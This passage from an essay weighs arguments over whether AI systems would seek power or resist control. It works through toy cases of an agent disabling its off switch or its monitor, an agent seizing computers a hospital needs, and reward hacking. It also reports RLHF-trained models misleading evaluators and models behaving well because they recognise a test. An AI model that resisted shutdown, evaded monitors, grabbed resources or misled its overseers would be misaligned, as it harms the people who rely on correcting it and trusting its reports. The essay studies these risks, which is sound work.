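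Kaplan is right that a chatbot does nothing until someone types. But an AI agent keeps working by itself after one instruction, and a system's passivity beforehand is poor evidence of how it will behave once started. A guided missile also does nothing until launch. Kaplan partly accepts this. He told Lehmann that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but can't bite, and that agents are different.

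Pinker and Kaplan both combine the argument with a second one, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing past the human level. Kaplan compares intelligence to beauty. This second argument has weakened in recent years. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, and Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models has been better than the last at nearly everything. But the argument about ambition doesn't depend on the second one, because if ability and ambition are separate, they remain separate however capable a machine becomes.

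### Clever elephants and quarrelsome hens

Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, though competing males occasionally fight. A difference between the sexes of one species is hard to attribute to intelligence, so something else must explain why the males fight, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

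Less intelligent animals strengthen the case. Hens keep strict ranks. The phrase "pecking order" comes from the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who worked out about a century ago which hens in a flock could peck which others without being pecked back. Interest in dominance can therefore be weak in intelligent animals and strong in much simpler ones.

The hens also suggest that testosterone is too narrow an explanation, since hens are female. Hens and male elephants both compete for rank, which brings the hens food and the elephants mates, and animals that competed successfully left more descendants. This supports the claim that dominance comes from selection rather than from intelligence. It also suggests checking whether anything in a machine's training rewarded getting the better of others.

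Most people who fear AI agree that intelligence is only a means. In 2012 Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine ambitious, kind or restrained. Pinker's side and Bostrom's therefore share a premise but draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who uses it to dismiss the power-hungry robot can't also assume that a sufficiently clever machine would be nice.

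### What follows from not having evolved

According to the subtitle of Zador and LeCun's article, AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn't develop the survival instinct". This inference is too quick, because the same reasoning would show that AI can't be intelligent. Natural selection produced human intelligence too, as Zador and LeCun point out, but AI systems have become intelligent without it. Engineering might also produce other traits that evolution gave humans, including a survival instinct.

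They could answer that developers work extremely hard to produce intelligence, and hardly anyone is trying to produce a lust for power. This is a good answer, and it makes the argument stronger against some motives than against others. Pride, resentment and the desire for status are elaborate. A creature that has them must keep track of its standing, mind losing it and care what particular others think. It would be a strange coincidence if training assembled all of that with nothing favouring it. (Whether a model could pick such motives up from human writing is another matter.)

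An unintended aim is much simpler, and developers have already produced plenty. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race, even though its boat caught fire and crashed into others. OpenAI had not intended this, and it can be explained without crediting the program with a human love of points. So the lack of an evolutionary history is good evidence against human-like motives but much weaker evidence against aims in general.

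### Two meanings of "goal"

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have worked out the evolutionary argument in the most detail. Their paper in *Philosophical Studies*, *The Selfish Machine?*, responds to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks pointed out that natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully variants spread, so it can happen outside biology. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the successful ones get copied more. He concluded that selfish systems, those that gain influence at others' expense, would tend to win out.

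Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these minimal conditions, but they argue that selection becomes less like what happens in the wild as intelligent planners take charge of it. They compare AI development to domestication. Natural selection kept the traits that helped wolves' ancestors find food, fight off rivals and stay alive. Dogs' ancestors had to please the breeders who decided which animals mated, and who often chose docile ones. AI developers likewise decide which systems to continue or drop, and they have every reason to prefer obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich think this holds even in a fiercely competitive market, because customers don't want aggressive products.

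In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people miss this because they use the word "goal" for two different things. The goals of evolved creatures are non-negotiable bundles of drives that hold across situations, tied to a coherent sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. The goals of digital systems are narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry thinks debates about AI takeover start with the second meaning and shift to the first without anyone noticing, which makes it easy to then attribute selfishness, aggression and hoarding to AI.

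The distinction is useful because a person who wants to finish a report still wants to eat and be respected once it is done, and a program's ability to write one doesn't imply anything comparable. But a system could fit neither of Boudry's two descriptions. He says that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, which fits Deep Blue, since its programmers wrote the scoring function. Nobody writes down a language model's targets that way. They come out of training, and the boat in the lagoon shows that what scores well can differ from what the programmers had in mind. A system could have a target that is neither an inherited drive nor one that anybody chose. It could also pursue a narrow target for a long time and work around obstacles without any sense of self. Boudry's account doesn't rule out such a system, which could still do harm.

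### Is a model's deception real?

Boudry treats deception in the same way. In biology, he writes, to deceive is to send false information that benefits one's own survival or reproduction, whether consciously or not. A moth doesn't know that the markings on its wings are deceptive, but the genes for those markings spread because the deception works. Once a company has deployed a language model, by contrast, the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry concludes that some models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that professes undying love only appears to feel it.

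This definition is narrower than the ordinary one. A prisoner who lies to his interrogators to protect his comrades, and dies for it, has deceived them even though he gained nothing. Boudry also limits the claim to models "once deployed". During training, something does depend on whether a model fools people. When human raters score a model's answers, a false answer that convinces them gets reinforced because it convinced them. Natural selection shaped the moth's wings in a similar way.

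Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people with limited time judge whether a model's answers were right, before and after it was trained on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After the training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right, for instance by citing evidence selectively or writing code that passed the checks people were likely to run.

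Boudry could fairly reply that no lasting agent profited from any of this, and these results are no sign of a hidden ambition. But calling the deception an appearance only supports a conclusion about who benefits. Someone who acts on the wrong answer is still misled, and Boudry grants that even the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026 three biologists and AI scholars published a paper in the journal PNAS warning of "evolvable AI", including systems that fully replicate themselves and evolve outside human control. They also argued against Boudry and Friederich. PNAS then published a commentary by Boudry and a short reply from the three, and Boudry has given his account of the exchange.

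The three had asked in their paper whether the world was nearing "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of wild selection behind it, whereas today's AI systems have been domesticated for their entire existence. They replied that he had missed their point, which was that people already knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which runaway AI systems would cause trouble. He is surely right, but this is a reason to be more cautious about letting such systems loose. Boudry supports the paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, but resists its general appeal to the precautionary principle, which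 he says ignores the harm of doing without a technology. His example is nuclear power, where exaggerated fears kept countries burning fossil fuels whose pollution killed tens of thousands.

The more important disagreement is about how much control breeders have. The three authors argued that people will increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he points out that dog breeders were in the same position for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes, and still got the dogs they wanted.

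Farmers, however, have sometimes bred animals they didn't want. When breeders pick the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared cage, they may be picking bullies, which do well at the expense of their cage-mates. In an experiment he began at Purdue University in 1982, the geneticist William Muir instead kept hens in family groups and bred from the groups that did best as a whole. Over two generations, yearly deaths in the cages fell from 68% to 9%. Domestication can therefore favour aggression, even when the farmer only wants eggs, if the farmer judges hens individually. Muir also selected by outward results, but he largely got rid of the problem by judging the group instead.

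AI developers may find it harder to do what Muir did. A hen doesn't know what the breeder is looking for, but a language model has read a good deal about how people test language models, so it might behave well during a test partly because it recognises the test. Boudry's comparison with dogs is least convincing here, since a breeder could generally trust that a dog that was gentle in the yard would be gentle at home.

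### One agent or a collection of parts

A takeover also seems to require something to carry it out. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced AI, questions whether developers will build any such thing. Boudry quotes him on "compound AI systems", in which dozens of specialised models start up when needed, do a brief task and stop, with no lasting entity in charge. Drexler adds that selection in AI development acts on a model's parameters, architecture and training methods, rather than on whole systems trying to stay alive, as it does with animals.

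Séb Krier of Google makes a related criticism of *Plan A*, the optimistic scenario that the AI Futures Project published after *AI 2027*. In his view, it still assumes that capability "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The project replied that its scenario includes many AIs with many different goals, and that experts at the leading companies talk about AI motivations because this helps them predict what the systems will do. Boudry thinks the first part of this reply misses the point, and he seems to be right. "Unitary" refers to how coherent a single system's goals are, so a world with a thousand AIs might contain a thousand unified agents or none.

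Drexler and Krier show that AI can be highly capable without being an agent with a lasting will. People could get scientific discoveries from a collection of narrow services, for example. But this doesn't rule out AI with lasting aims. A collection of parts can pursue an aim that none of the parts has, as when a company drills for oil for a century while all its employees are replaced. Customers also want agents that can complete long jobs by themselves. In 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks agents could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months. An agent that can do a week's work has to keep its purpose for the whole week. That doesn't mean it will have any purpose once the work is finished, so Drexler may be right on that point.

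### Could training or the market favour self-preservation?

Training repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers. Unlike animals, models in training don't compete for food or die without offspring when they fail. But training does strengthen some kinds of behaviour over others, and in some conditions it could strengthen behaviour that keeps a model in operation.

Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a task, and a monitoring program stops it early in one run out of five. On average it earns 0.8 points. Now suppose that it occasionally disables the monitor. Those runs always earn the full point, so the algorithm makes disabling the monitor more likely. This can happen only if the agent is able to interfere with the monitor and sometimes does so during training, and if nothing in the scoring penalises it. But it doesn't take a fear of death, or any ancestors. (The worry about instrumental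 goals starts from the more general observation that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any task, as Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, explains.)

Developers can remove this pressure, at least in simple cases. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that one standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, does not learn in the long run to avoid being interrupted by its operators, and that a small change gives another, Sarsa, the same property. The difference is whether an algorithm's estimates of future reward take the interruptions into account. That supports Boudry's general position, because the people who design the training decide what it favours. It also means that they have to recognise that they are making this choice, and make it correctly.

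Markets select too, and they select whole products, which is closer to what Drexler says is missing from AI development. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and flattery, with GPT-5. Users attached to the old model protested so loudly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The qualities that attached people to GPT-4o helped it survive, and would have done so whether or not it had any interest in surviving. If companies notice which models people refuse to give up, and train the next ones to resemble them, such qualities will spread. Dogs have become more numerous in a similar way, because people find puppies appealing.

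This is still domestication, as Boudry and Friederich would point out. People chose GPT-4o because they liked it, and OpenAI retired it in February 2026 despite renewed protests. But the case casts doubt on their assumption that buyers will select for safety. Buyers choose what they can see and enjoy, and a company under pressure from competitors may prefer an agent that finishes the job to one that stops to ask permission. Neither preference would give an AI system ambition in the human sense, but both could favour systems that are hard to switch off because the systems or their users resist.

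### Dangerous without ambition

Most people who make the projection argument do not think AI is safe. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Kaplan told Mounk that he would object whenever anyone described these systems as having intentions, but he also said they could do a lot of damage, and compared them to a toy that a child might choke on. Boudry notes that a virus can cause havoc even though it may not "want" to kill you.

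Given how much Zador and LeCun concede, their argument is best read as being about evidence. It removes one reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, which is that they are becoming very capable and capable humans often seek it. They are right to reject that reason, but rejecting it doesn't give us a reason to expect that AI systems won't seek power. They overreach in concluding that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". The comparison with elephants can't settle that, because keeping command of a system depends on what its training has favoured and on how well people can monitor and stop it.

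The same caution applies to the scenario that Pinker (2026) finds so hard to believe. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. The passage mentions no hatred, pride or wish to rule, though it is easy to read the AI as a conqueror. The AI is trying to expand, and people are in its way. The projection argument gives a good reason to ask where an aim like that would come from, and *AI 2027* should explain it. If it can do so by relying only on how people train AI systems, pointing out that ambition is a human trait will not refute the explanation.

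## The view that conflict needs aims but no human motives

Many people who fear AI agree with Pinker that a clever machine need not be ambitious, but they find this less reassuring than he does. They think a system without pride, hatred or fear of death can still come into conflict with people if it is working towards some outcome, people are in the way or have something it could use, and it is able to get past them or take what they have.

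### What intelligence leaves open

Both camps accept some version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his deliberately silly examples, a being far cleverer than us might spend its existence counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or calculating the decimal places of pi.

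The orthogonality thesis includes the words "more or less" because a very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent. The words "in principle" limit the thesis to which minds could exist, leaving open which ones companies will build. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being useful, which presumably makes some aims much more likely than others. So orthogonality only removes one reason for expecting an AI system to have good aims, and can't show that it will have harmful ones.

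Some philosophers reject even this claim. They argue that if there are moral truths, and nobody can fully understand them without being moved by them, then a mind that understood everything would behave well. Bostrom answered that a system could plan superbly without that kind of understanding. His answer seems good enough for judging danger, since the planning is what people have to worry about.

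### Expecting kindness is projection too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, also thinks that people project themselves onto machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he recalled old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The woman looked attractive to the artist, so he drew a monster that felt the same, presumably without considering whether a giant insect would. Yudkowsky argues that we predict other people by consulting our own reactions, which works because human brains are so similar. We predict AI systems this way just as readily, and nothing warns us that they lack this similarity.

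Anthropomorphism can lead people to expect friendly machines as easily as cruel ones. *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, describes biologists who, before the mid-1960s, expected predators to limit their own breeding so that the group wouldn't run out of food. Michael Wade later tried something similar in the laboratory by repeatedly breeding from the groups of flour beetles with the fewest adults. The beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae instead of limiting their breeding. Most people trying to solve overcrowding would reject that plan almost before considering it, and Yudkowsky thought the biologists had unknowingly assumed that evolution would too. An AI system that ranks plans only by how well they work wouldn't reject one for being cruel, and anyone who assumes it would is projecting a conscience onto it.

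This doesn't show that inhuman processes tend towards cruelty, since Muir's hens became gentler when he selected whole groups. Muir bred from the cages that did best and Wade from the groups with the fewest adults, and each got what he selected for through whatever traits produced it. Unlike evolution, a language model has processed a vast number of human reactions to cruel plans, which gives it some chance of acquiring a scruple against them. Yudkowsky's warning applies most directly to people who expect intelligence alone to produce kindness.

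Yudkowsky also criticized people who conclude that an AI will do something because it could, without asking what it would be aiming at. In his example, someone observes that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He heard the same reasoning from people who said that AI could wipe us out and therefore would, and from people who said that it could cure diseases and therefore would.

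The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's attitude "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence. The fear of conflict needs an argument beyond this mistrust, because a machine that doesn't care about people might leave them alone.

### Different aims, same means

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, asks readers to imagine a chess-playing robot built without special precautions. The paper argues that the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and wins more of them with more computing power. By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that will appear unless the designers counteract them.

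Deep Blue's makers took no such precautions, and it did none of this. It searched only chess positions, so it couldn't represent someone turning it off, let alone plan around it. Omohundro's robot has to model the world beyond the board, including the fact that it can be turned off. Today's AI agents can write accurately about their own off switches, and their tools let them act on much more than a chess game.

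Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom claimed that a few instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources. Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, illustrates the first item by pointing out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Pursuing these goals requires only what Clark calls "competence aimed at a goal".

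Pinker has said that only a clueless engineer would build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. He may well be right, but the engineer in Russell's example only asked the robot to fetch coffee.

### An agent with a dull task

Suppose an agent has to transcribe 10,000 handwritten weather records by Friday. It scores 1 if somebody finishes the job in time and 0 otherwise, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. Saying that it "prefers" an action means only that the action has a higher expected score than the alternatives.

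On Wednesday the agent processes an email in which its operator says he will switch it off that evening to free up the computer. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it stays on, but if it is switched off, a clerk will have to do the work by hand, with a 10% chance of finishing by Friday. The agent could try to disable the remote switch, with an 80% chance of success.

Deferring to the operator has an expected score of 0.10. Trying to disable the switch has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the agent prefers to do that. The calculation has no term for the agent's own survival, which we can check by changing who takes over the job. If the operator planned to give it to a newer agent with a 95% chance of finishing, instead of to the clerk, deferring would score 0.95 and resisting would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91. The old agent would then let itself be switched off,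 which a creature that feared death would be less willing to do.

Other changes reverse the preference too.

| Change to the example | Score for deferring | Score for resisting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.74 | Resists |
| A newer agent will take over | 0.95 | 0.91 | Defers |
| Tampering costs 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Defers |
| Tampering costs 0.7, but the operator notices only half the time | 0.10 | 0.39 | Resists |
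| Deferring earns 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Defers |

The designer can therefore make an agent defer by choosing the right numbers, but the choice is delicate. A penalty for resisting works only if the agent expects people to notice. A reward for deferring has to exceed 0.64 in this case, or the agent will still resist. If the reward exceeds 0.80, the agent does better switched off than working undisturbed, so it gains by provoking the operator into switching it off. *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues about building systems that let people correct them, describes this problem.

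A more capable agent has a better chance of disabling the switch. Its gain from trying is that chance multiplied by 0.8, the difference between the agent's odds of finishing and the clerk's. An agent that would succeed one time in twenty gains only 0.04, so a penalty of 0.1 is enough to deter it. The same penalty would not stop an agent that would succeed four times in five, because that agent gains 0.64. Both agents have the same aim, and neither has real motives. So a system that behaved well while it was weak may behave differently once it is strong, even if its aim stays the same.

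Russell's preferred remedy is to make the agent unsure whether its work is good. He and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analysed the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose the agent puts a 60% chance on its work doing the operator good, worth 1, and a 40% chance on its doing harm, worth −1. Carrying on has an expected value of 0.2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Leaving the decision to an operator who knows whether the work is good has an expected value of 0.6, because he will stop the work only if it is harmful, so the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason weakens if the operator makes mistakes, and with these numbers it disappears if he is right 60% of the time or less. It also disappears if the agent becomes certain that its work is good and thinks the operator might misjudge it.

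All these remedies still assume that the agent adds up expected results. Clark would rather drop that assumption. At a seminar on AI alignment in spring 2026, he argued against other participants who thought one must always optimise everything, and sided with Immanuel Kant, who held that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. An agent that refused on principle to tamper with its switch would never calculate the 0.74. Language models do seem to pick up many rules and habits from training, and instrumental convergence does not prove that a calculation will override them.

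### Wanting the same things

Planters have cleared a great deal of orangutan forest in Borneo and Sumatra to grow oil palms. Probably few of them had anything against the orangutans, which were living on land the planters wanted.

A similar conflict could arise over computers. Suppose an agent shares 100 processors with a hospital's scan-reading software, which needs 40. The agent has a 50% chance of meeting a deadline with 20 processors, 70% with 40, 80% with 60, 85% with 80 and 87% with all 100. If its score depends only on meeting the deadline, it takes all 100, although the last 20 add only two percentage points, and the hospital's patients wait. The agent didn't set out to beat the hospital, which doesn't figure in its calculations.

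If each block of twenty processors costs the agent 0.06, it stops at 60 and leaves the hospital its 40, because the next block would raise the agent's chance of success by only 0.05. At a price of 0.04 the agent would take 80 and leave only 20, so the price has to be about right. People handle conflicts in much the same way, with property, prices and courts, and a system that can't evade those has reason to trade. Conflict becomes more likely when taking is cheaper than paying, which again depends on what the system can do without being stopped or penalised.

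OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture and presented as its author's own view, describes how people could lose out with even less conflict. In its example, a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to give the AI systems control, and competitors have to follow. Eventually the market might serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. The essay allows that this could turn out well for us if the machines held humans in high regard. The competitive pressure in this story comes from companies, and no AI system has to seize control because people hand it over gradually for ordinary business reasons.

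### Does the machine have to want anything?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* treats this as a retreat by people who used to predict malign intentions and now insist that intentions are irrelevant. It argues that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if the machines do become conscious, and that whether an AI system really wants things matters because it affects what the system will do.

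An inner life makes no difference for the agent with the weather records, since the sum comes to 0.74 either way. But the objection has some force against inferring that a system will pursue the same aim in other settings. Stockfish pursues checkmate relentlessly but has never tried to tamper with an opponent's clock. A person who badly wanted to win might consider it, because human desires carry over from one setting to another. An aim instilled by training may be tied to the setting where it was rewarded. The question is therefore whether a system keeps working towards an outcome in new circumstances, and consciousness is neither a necessary nor an obvious test of that.

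Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce aims that are alien to us. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, disputes one of their central arguments by proposing that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. If human-like motives aren't necessary for a system to be dangerous, they might not be necessary for it to be safe either. Most owners of guard dogs, for example, feel safe with an animal whose mind is very different from their own.

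### What Thorstad thinks nobody has shown

The most thorough recent criticism of the view comes from a philosopher, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims:

1. Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

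Bostrom's definition contains the first two claims and treats the second as a consequence of the first. Thorstad offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people who pursue money go on to seek control of the world. An argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on the third claim, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it.

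One attempt to defend this view appeals to misalignment, which roughly means that a system has goals people wouldn't want it to have. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this loss. Known training accidents are much milder. One agent, which earned points for having few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

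Those were very simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that a language model would go wrong in the same way. Russell imagined a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would do that, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the plan as monstrous, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do many hours into a hard task, since the model doesn't have to give anything up to answer an ethics question well.

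### Can mathematics settle it?

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a firmer footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Thorstad gives their definition of the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

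V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The average is over the different rewards the agent might have. Roughly, a state has high power if an agent there could do well at whatever its goal turned out to be.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards. In a toy version, a patient agent chooses to spend the rest of its time either switched off or in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and 18 of them give the top reward to one of the other three states, so the agent avoids being switched off in three quarters of cases.

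One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and the further claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is only a conjecture. An agent with plenty of power in the paper's sense might use it to save whales. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, also finds that agents tend to favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering people could close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

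In a clever objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If nine dream states replace the single off state in the toy version, the top reward falls in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. If the counting argument works, people can therefore neutralise most agents by offering them Dreamland. Thorstad sympathises with a different answer: it seems obvious that an agent wouldn't care how many ways there are to count sheep, so counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

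He adds that shuffling rewards reveals little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would multiply the shuffles that make him a criminal. These possible shuffles don't make him more likely to rob her, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling, and training doesn't assign an AI system's values that way either.

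### What his opponents can say

Thorstad asks for more than some of his opponents need. Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad starts from, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power on a large scale, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. But people who think disaster is nearly certain, such as Yudkowsky, need something like the strong claim, and they haven't proved it.

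Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed the point about shuffling in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that would have earned it the same rewards in training. They proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Training narrows the possible goals, but it does little to constrain how they value states that never came up. Thorstad would presumably ask why the agent should be equally likely to learn any of the remaining goals, a question no theorem can settle, since a model trained on human writing may be more likely to learn the decent ones.

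Thorstad's bank robbery example may be less reassuring than he intends. People have scruples partly because they evolved among others whose goodwill they needed. Pinker's side says that AI systems lack evolved ambition because they lack that history. By the same reasoning, they also lack evolved sympathy, so any restraint they have must come from training. Thorstad can reasonably think that training will supply it, but his confidence then depends on how well the training works, as does his opponents' fear.

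He is right that the strong claim doesn't follow just from a system having goals. The weaker claims still hold, and what they describe is enough to cause trouble on a smaller scale. The agent with the weather records disables a switch it should have left alone, which is a failure of control whether or not the agent would ever go further.

### Alexander's answer to Pinker

Scott Alexander replied to Pinker's open letter with one of his own. He disputed Pinker's arguments in order, beginning with the one against treating intelligence as a single quantity. Pinker thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

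Alexander answers that he can rely on the record of progress from one model to the next, without a theory of intelligence. Early models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then one more. GPT-4 could, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. Finally, he mentions a spoof paper from 2017 that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

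This answers Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a quantity. It also helps the case for conflict, because Alexander notes that models that get better at translation and sonnets also get better at agency and at pursuing long tasks, and Omohundro's robot would need those skills. But it doesn't answer two of Pinker's other points. A brilliant system may still have to wait months for the results of an experiment, which limits how fast it could gain power over the physical world. And we learn nothing about what a system is aiming at from rising scores on every test, as Yudkowsky's cheesecakes were meant to show.

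Alexander's argument relies on the belief that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the quarrel, singles out this belief. The boat in the lagoon shows that such goals are possible. Readers of *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* quoted Pinker's jibe about an "alpha-male lust for domination" as proof that he had missed the argument. The jibe doesn't rule out such goals, since the boat had one without lusting for anything. But one unintended goal in a racing game does little to show that a system would cover the prairies with factories.

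Pinker makes a better objection in remarks that Marginal Revolution published in 2023, which is that his opponents stack one dubious assumption on another. Carlsmith had already set out his assumptions openly in a 2021 report, which broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. He put the probability at 65% that powerful AI agents become feasible by 2070, 80% that people have strong incentives to build them, 40% that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, 65% that some of those seek power on a large scale, 40% that this grows into the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% that the result is a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

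Pinker reports that Alexander's estimates of the risk of extinction have ranged from one in five to one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". That is a fair criticism of their precision, but splitting an estimate into six parts, as Carlsmith does, at least shows where people disagree. Carlsmith's two lowest numbers concern how hard it is to train systems to have the aims we want and whether people could contain the failures, and neither number comes from instrumental convergence.

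## The view that human-like language hides who is responsible

Pinker and Alexander disagree about what an AI system might want. Many critics of the AI industry object to saying that a machine wants anything, or that it thinks, decides or "goes rogue". They argue that AI systems are products, and that these verbs make them sound cleverer than they are. They also argue that when a product harms someone, this wording leads people to blame the machine and pay less attention to the company that built it. AI researchers first made the complaint about cleverness fifty years ago.

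### A program called UNDERSTAND

Programmers usually name each part of a program after what it is supposed to do. Such a name is a mnemonic, meant to help the programmer remember. Its meaning doesn't affect how the program runs, so a programmer can change the name throughout and the program will run exactly as before.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues kept naming programs after abilities the programs had not been shown to have. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed proving, and is probably the first person to be misled by the name. McDermott recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it carried out some part of understanding. He called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics". One of his examples was the General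 Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s that could solve certain puzzles. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

McDermott was making fun of his own profession and, according to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, admitted to the faults he ridiculed. Renaming the loop only removes the unearned support that the old name gave, so the researcher has to produce evidence. McDermott didn't claim that no program could understand anything, and giving a program a dull name doesn't show that it fails to understand.

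### From the laboratory to the newspaper

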